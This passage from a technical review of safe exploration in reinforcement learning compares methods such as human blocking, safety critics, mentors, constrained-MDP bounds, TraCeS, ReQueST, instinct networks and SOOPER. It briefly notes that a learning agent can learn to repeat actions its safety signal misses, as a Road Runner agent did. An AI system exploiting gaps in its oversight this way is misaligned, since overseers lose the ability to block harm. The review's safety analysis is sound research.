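| Conservative safety critics (2020) | A failure flag | After the harm | Filter on actions and penalty on the policy | A way to recognise failure, and an acceptable failure rate | A bound on failures, too loose to help at the tested settings |
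| HACO (2022) | A driver who takes over | Before the harm, if the driver is quick enough | Executed action, value network and takeover cost | A skilled and attentive driver | None |
| Rule penalty for language-model agents (2026) | A program that checks the whole run | After the harm | Reward | Written rules, and a limit on what a breach can earn | The best run obeys the rules, but training may not find it |

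Human intervention, the safety layer and HACO can stop a hazardous action the first time the agent proposes it, because a person is watching or a model trained on earlier data predicts the outcome. DQN-F relies on a safeguard that blocks the action regardless of what the agent has learned. With the other four methods, the signal arrives after the harm, so the agent must commit violations to learn from them. A trained safety critic can block actions, but it needs examples of failure first.

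The methods also differ in what the model learns to predict. Intrinsic fear, the safety layer and safety critics predict a predefined event, such as a fall or a measurement crossing its limit. If the action goes ahead, the outcome shows whether the prediction was right. The Blocker predicts a person's judgement, so checking its prediction means asking the person again.

A learned copy of supplied safety information can come close to the original, as the classifier of valid actions in Craftax did. The classifier had to learn from correct labels, so the agent needed the supplied list at first but could eventually do without it.

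### Why an agent cannot learn everything by exploring

García and Fernández argued that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment a computer could simulate, these agents eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. This is a weak standard, since an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by acting as well as the trap allows.

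The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself.

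In the proof, the agent must be ready for every computable environment. One of these behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has tried a certain plan 50 times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that gave up after 49 tries would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any plan and any number of tries, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often. If one plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 tries and about 0.005% after 10,000.

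Arguably, nobody needs an agent that does well in every computable environment. An agent can escape the theorem if it may ignore very unlikely possibilities, such as a plan that has failed 49 times bringing endless reward on the fiftieth. But someone has to tell the agent what it may ignore, and that is supplied information.

Another reply is that the agent could weigh the risk of exploring against the likely benefit, as a Bayesian agent does. Cohen and colleagues agree that such an agent may sensibly stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this time will never come, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the action fails at step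 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it will never give a reward, and it stops exploring because another try has an expected value of at most 0.455.

Whether a Bayesian agent stops in time depends on its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with. The prior is also supplied safety information, and it may be wrong. In the experiments in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the world may contain a trap, and the Bayesian agents start with a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 that it does. The paper's alternative agent does not assign a probability to the trap's existence, so it does not depend on someone choosing the right number.

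The theorem does not establish how soon disaster will come, so it is not an argument against an agent that explores for a month and then stops. It also does not apply where the agent can recover from every mistake, as in a simulator that resets after each episode. Much reinforcement learning theory assumes such an environment, and Cohen and colleagues worry that this has misled researchers designing exploration for dangerous environments.

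### Asking for help, or doing nothing

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and mentor policies, and is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more by deferring. They prove that the chance of deferring falls to zero over time and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The guarantee covers only exploration, because Mentee could still enter a trap that it wrongly believes to be safe.

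Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid world where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Cohen and colleagues consider blocking, as in the Atari experiments, a better solution than a mentor when the overseer can recognise risky actions. They argue for a mentor because people may never take some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions themselves, yet might not recognise the danger if they saw an agent begin it. A demonstration can therefore provide safety information that a flag would miss.

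Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, showed that in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The rate of questions and the total chance of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own risk then both approach zero.

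*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn reward. It illustrates the need for outside information with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand.

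Their guarantee weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With n numbers and T steps, the limit on the agent's lost reward grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the limit after a million steps is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the limit would be close to the total number of steps.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent that has no mentor and can either follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of zero. They assume that the policy works well in one familiar situation and that its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If the policy earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and its reward falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance from that situation, it earns at least 0 at a distance of 5 but could earn as little as −9.5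 at a distance of 100. The agent can therefore explore nearby situations and abstain in distant ones.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent that always acts on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can learn safely, and the agent should always abstain. Their agent has no mentor, but it must still be supplied with where its policy works, how to measure unfamiliarity, and the assumption that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car in the fast lane.

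### What it costs never to exceed a budget

A cost budget can be loose or strict, and a strict one takes more data. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much more for a problem with S states and A actions. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. To get within ε of the best possible reward while going over budget by at most ε, an algorithm needs a number of samples in the order of

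SAH³/ε².

This is the same as for a problem with no constraint at all. If the final policy must not exceed the budget, the number rises to

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

The Slater constant ζ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraint. Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems of this kind.

The strict version needs (H/ζ)² times as much data, where ζ is how far below budget the safest policy can stay. With γ = 0.99, H is 100, so the strict version needs 4 times as much data when ζ is 50, 100 times as much when ζ is 10, and 10,000 times as much when ζ is 1. The algorithm also requires a value for ζ, which it can estimate to within a factor of 2 from extra samples.

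A proof by Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, helps explain this factor. The algorithm uses a budget lowered by Δ so that it still meets the original budget despite estimation errors. One way to meet the lower budget is to follow the safest policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time and the best policy otherwise, which lowers the cost by Δ and loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward. For the loss to stay below ε, Δ can be at most εζ/H, so the cost estimates must be accurate to within that amount. Estimates that are H/ζ times as accurate need (H/ζ)² times as much data.

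For tasks that never end, the strict bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) depends on the margin in the same way, growing with 1/(ε²ζ²).

None of this makes exploration safe, because "strict" describes the policy the algorithm returns. Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that shows the result of any action in any state, so the algorithm does no harm while learning. Liu and colleagues prove nearly the same bounds for an agent that has to act in the environment, but they let spare budget in some training episodes make up for excess cost in others. If ten episodes go 20 over budget and ten stay 20 under, the total violation is zero.

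The returned policy can hide violations in the same way because it is a mixture that picks at random among the policies from training. An equal mixture of a policy with a cost of 45 and one with a cost of 5 meets a budget of 25, yet half its episodes would come from the policy that exceeds the budget by 20. The theorems also assume a problem small enough to store in a table, so they do not predict how much data a deep network needs.

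Keeping every training policy within budget requires more knowledge. According to Liaw and Plaut, algorithms that do this generally assume a limit on the harm of any single step and a starting policy that meets the constraint with a known margin. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the starting policies stay under the budget by a fixed amount. As long as the learned models are accurate enough, this margin lets the algorithm keep accepting those policies as safe, so it always has a safe policy to use.

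### How accurate a signal must be

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 catastrophic actions during training, and a signal blocks each one it recognises. The expected number of catastrophes is 1,000 times the signal's miss rate, so keeping it below one requires a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. Even that is a poor standard for something that must never happen, because a catastrophe could still occur.

| Miss rate | Expected catastrophes | Chance of none |
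| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

At the miss rate from its own evaluation, TS-Guard, the checker for language-model agents, would let through about 105 of 1,000 attempts.

Showing that a signal is accurate enough is also hard. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 dangerous examples with no misses. To show a rate below 1 in 20,000, the tester needs about 60,000. The overseers in Pong collected 120 dangerous examples in 4.4 hours, so collecting 3,000 would have taken about 110 hours, even if the agent had kept attempting catastrophes at the same rate.

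The calculation assumes that misses are independent. This is optimistic for a learning agent, which may learn to repeat whatever the signal misses, as the Road Runner agent did.

A designer can also reduce the number of attempts. The trained Pong agent would attempt about 120 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes, so a miss rate below 1 in 120 would let through fewer than one on average. Penalties and blocking therefore work well together. Adding a second signal also helps, but only if it fails in different situations. Two signals that miss 1 in 50 and 1 in 20 would together miss 1 in 1,000 if their errors were independent. If both depend on the same camera, fog could make both fail at once.

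### What false alarms cost

When a false alarm replaces the agent's chosen action, the agent loses the difference in reward between the two actions. Suppose an agent chooses a million safe actions, and the signal wrongly blocks 1% of them. If each replacement earns 0.2 less, the agent loses 2,000 in total reward. Preventing a catastrophe may justify that loss.

The loss of exploration can be worse, because false alarms tend to recur in the same places. If a signal always blocks the only doorway to a goal, the agent will never reach the goal or learn that the doorway was safe, even though the signal's overall false-alarm rate may be tiny. In Liaw and Plaut's model, too, an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. An accident may expose a missed hazard, but a false alarm can go unnoticed throughout training. A flag that arrives late, as takeovers often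 do in driving, causes both errors because it misses the bad action and marks a later one instead.

A designer who can put a price on both errors can calculate the best threshold. Let p be the probability that an action is catastrophic, L the harm if it is, and B the loss from blocking a safe action. Blocking is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B/(B + L).

If a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the signal should block any action with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. Learned models are rarely accurate at such low probabilities, so conservative critics are deliberately trained to overestimate the risk. If no amount of reward could justify a catastrophe, the agent must refuse every action that carries any risk. In most real environments, it would then do nothing unless someone could guarantee that certain actions were safe.

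### TraCeS: finding the unsafe steps in a rejected run

Several methods reduce how much information people have to supply, but still require some. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) needs people to label only whether a run, or the part of it up to some point, was acceptable. The agent never sees a cost or a budget, and a network has to infer which steps made a run unacceptable.

The network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable. Suppose four steps get the factors 1, 0.98, 0.3 and 0.99. Their product is 0.29, so the network predicts that a person will reject the run, mainly because of the third step. Taking the negative logarithm of each factor gives costs of 0, 0.02, 1.20 and 0.01, which an ordinary constrained algorithm can use. To have at least 90% of runs accepted, the algorithm keeps the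 average total cost below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average.

Low and colleagues labeled a run acceptable if the simulator's hidden cost totaled at most 25. The table shows how often each method's average cost was within that limit on the eight main tasks.

| Method | Safety information | Tasks within budget | Labelled runs per task |
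| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | True cost and budget | 5 of 8 | None |
| PPO with PID controller | True cost and budget | 7 of 8 | None |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | Labels and budget | 7 of 8 | 3,244 to 15,227 |
| Simple network | Labels only | 3 of 8 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| TraCeS | Labels only | 8 of 8 | 2,749 to 5,830 |

TraCeS earned 79% to 99% as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the eight tasks and 54% more on the eighth. The safety costs were measured in tests, not during training, and labels given after a run ends cannot prevent violations during that run. In a small study with a human labeller and 100 labelled runs per training run, TraCeS also had a higher share of acceptable runs than the two other methods that learn from labels.

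The estimated costs usually peaked near the step where the hidden total passed 25. This placement is correct for a single collision. But if an agent spends 26 steps in a danger zone, the last step is no worse than the first, which can't be inferred from the label.

### ReQueST: judging imagined behaviour

In ReQueST, the method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, people judge imagined behaviour. The first version learned its model of the environment from random exploration, which could be unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues replaced the random exploration with about 15,000 recordings of people moving carefully. People then rated 700 short clips by drawing a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge.

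The recordings included some accidental falls, which might have taught the model what falling looks like. Rahtz and colleagues therefore trained another version without the recordings that contained unsafe states, and its safety in tests did not change significantly. People's ratings of imagined approaches to the edge were apparently enough without those recordings.

The researchers also supplied some knowledge of the task by hand. The ratings rewarded being near an apple, which would have taught the agent to stand next to one, so a written rule added a bonus when an apple disappeared. The standard agent in the comparison received a penalty of only 1 for each fall, because penalties of 5 and 10 stopped it from learning the task. This small penalty may explain part of ReQueST's safety advantage.

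### Instinct networks: carrying hazard knowledge to a new task

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, train a second network to take over near hazards, then reuse it while a new policy learns a different task. The instinct network sees the state and the policy's proposed action. It outputs its own action and a number m between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out

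m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action).

The action comes mostly from the policy when m = 0.9 and mostly from the instinct when m = 0.1. This method blends two continuous actions, whereas SQRL's filter rejects risky actions.

The instinct learns on a practice task where collisions are acceptable, such as in a simulator. It works alongside a policy that has already learned to reach the goal but ignores hazards, which provides plenty of collisions to learn from. The instinct's reward is

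(1 − 100h) × m × r × 15,

where r is the agent's progress towards the goal and h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard zone. If the agent makes progress of 0.01 with m = 0.9, the instinct earns 0.135 when the agent is safe and loses about 13.4 when it is not. The factor m gives the instinct a reason to leave the policy alone when there is no danger. Taken literally, though, the formula also rewards the instinct when the agent enters a hazard zone while moving away from the goal, because r is then negative and the two minus signs cancel.

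Grbic and Risi tested the method on modified Safety Gym tasks with fixed danger zones. They report that the new policy had significantly fewer violations while learning than ordinary reinforcement learning, with similar task performance. A policy without the instinct network that had practised on a task with hazards also had fewer violations, but did significantly worse than the full method. These comparisons exclude collisions during practice.

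The method assumes that the same things are dangerous in every task and appear the same way in the sensor readings. The instinct would not have been trained on a hazard that was absent from the practice task. Ray and colleagues conjectured that prohibitions should transfer well, and this experiment supports that conjecture for a very simple prohibition.

### Policy priors: starting from a cautious policy

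A designer can also supply a policy that is known to be safe but performs poorly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that tries to improve on such a policy without exceeding the budget while learning. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the supplied policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the supplied policy takes over.

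Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has used 10. SOOPER predicts a further cost of 12 and adds 4 for uncertainty about the environment. The total of 26 exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. If more data later reduces the uncertainty allowance to 1, the total is 23 and the agent may take the same action. The agent may therefore do more as the model improves. Hans and colleagues' gas turbine test also checked what would happen if a backup policy took over after the next action.

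The agent plans in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is then a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely earn more reward on its own, and it gains nothing by relying on them.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy meets the budget in every training episode and the average gap to the best safe policy shrinks to zero. The proof requires the cautious policy to be safe under every model of the environment that the agent initially treats as plausible. It also requires reliable uncertainty estimates and a known limit on how abruptly the environment can respond to small changes. The experiments use disagreement among several neural networks to estimate uncertainty, and the proof does not show that these estimates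 are reliable.

In five simulated tasks where the environment differed from the one used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within its cost budget on every task throughout training. Cost was usually averaged over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. SOOPER was also used to train a real, small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the cautious policy while meeting its cost constraint throughout.

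| Method | Supervision | Violations | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TraCeS | 2,749 to 5,830 labelled runs per task | Average test cost within budget on all eight main tasks | 79% to 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on seven tasks, more on the eighth |
| ReQueST | 160 hours of careful exploration and 10 hours of ratings | 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard training | Two of three apples |
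| Instinct network | A practice task where collisions are acceptable | Fewer than ordinary training, not counting practice | Similar to ordinary training |
| SOOPER | A safe policy and assumptions about the environment | Within budget throughout training | About twice the safe policy's reward on the race car |

### Comparisons that do not hold across papers

Violation counts are not a reliable way to rank these methods. HACO had about one collision per 1,000 steps, while the Road Runner agent with a Blocker died once in 10,000 frames, but a frame of a slowed-down video game and a tenth of a second of driving are different amounts of exposure to danger. The hazards also differed. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, whereas HACO's driver had to deal with whatever the traffic did.

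Failure counts also cover different parts of training. Dalal and colleagues leave out data collection, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues include failures that occur when the critic is almost untrained. This difference alone could make Dalal and colleagues' safety layer look better. TraCeS and SOOPER both ran on tasks from the Safety Gym family, but TraCeS reports average cost in tests and SOOPER reports the highest average cost during training, so a method could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

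Percentage reductions are also hard to compare, because each depends on the baseline used. HACO's reduction is relative to an algorithm that trained for far longer, and the reduction for conservative critics is relative to methods already designed to avoid failure. The comparisons for intrinsic fear and DQN-F don't separate the benefit of the flags from the benefit of the algorithm, because the plain deep Q-networks never received the flags.

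Rankings should exclude DQN-F's rejected proposals, since they did no harm. A proved guarantee is also a different kind of evidence from an observed count of zero. Observing zero catastrophes in Pong does not guarantee the same result in another game, and a theorem covers only systems that meet its assumptions.

A fair comparison of learned and supplied safety information would require training the same algorithm on the same task with each kind of information, and counting the human hours, logged data and earlier violations that went into each version. None of the eight main studies included such a comparison.
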